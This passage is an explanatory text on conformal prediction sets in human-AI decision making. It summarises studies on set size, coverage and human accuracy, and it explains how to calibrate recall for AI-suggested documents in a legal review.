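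Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used people's actual answers to find the best coverage level. The shorter sets are always contained in the longer ones, so someone who finds the right answer in a long set would presumably also find it in a shorter set that still contains it. Each answer is then evidence about several levels, which takes fewer trials than testing every level separately. The researchers could not test this assumption for individual people, but on average people were more accurate with smaller sets that contained the right answer, except when the images were very easy.

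#### When sets become too long

Prediction sets do less well when there are many possible answers. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each from a collection with 1,000 categories. People had no help, the AI's first choice with its probability, its ten most likely answers with their probabilities, or a prediction set with 95% coverage.

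On ordinary images, people were no more accurate with prediction sets than with the other lists, and sometimes less accurate. On images distorted with effects such as blur or snow, prediction sets helped people more than the other lists did, especially when the sets were small. The distortion made the AI's top answers less reliable, while the sets grew longer and still contained the right answer fairly often. Even for ordinary images, about 5% of the sets contained more than 100 categories. Zhang and colleagues had expected smaller sets to be more useful, partly because long ones take more effort to read.

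Apart from the problem of length, a set doesn't show which of its answers are more credible, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. Adding a probability to each answer would help, if the probabilities are reliable. A set may also contain answers that don't belong in it. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets for images of cervical cells with the answers of several experts, and found that the sets reliably contained the correct class but often included unlikely ones too.

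### One right answer or many relevant documents

In these experiments, the person chooses only one answer to each question. The legal team needs every relevant document, so accepting one suggestion does not settle whether to accept the next. The team also has to search for relevant documents missing from the list. Requiring the reviewer to choose from the list would reduce the addition rate to zero, which would do the most harm under the conservative policy.

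High coverage doesn't guarantee high recall either. If we treat each document as a question with two possible answers, "relevant" and "not relevant", an AI that suggests nothing has zero recall but 90% coverage, as well as 90% accuracy, because 90% of the documents are not relevant.

To control recall, the team can calibrate on relevant documents only. With 19 known relevant documents and a target of 90%, it multiplies 20 (19 + 1) by 0.9 to get 18, and uses the 18th-highest score as the confidence threshold. The AI will then suggest, on average, at least 90% of the relevant documents that come from the same source as the 19. This sets the AI's recall in advance but doesn't limit the number of false suggestions.

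*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a method in which a person and an AI build a set of answers together. The person proposes answers before seeing any from the AI, much like Kunar's students, who did better when they searched before seeing the boxes. The AI then revises the proposal. With high probability, it must keep the right answer if the person included it and add it if the person didn't. Within those limits, it makes the set as small as possible. If the exchange continues for several rounds, the team can't calibrate the AI once beforehand, because each revision may change what the person proposes next.
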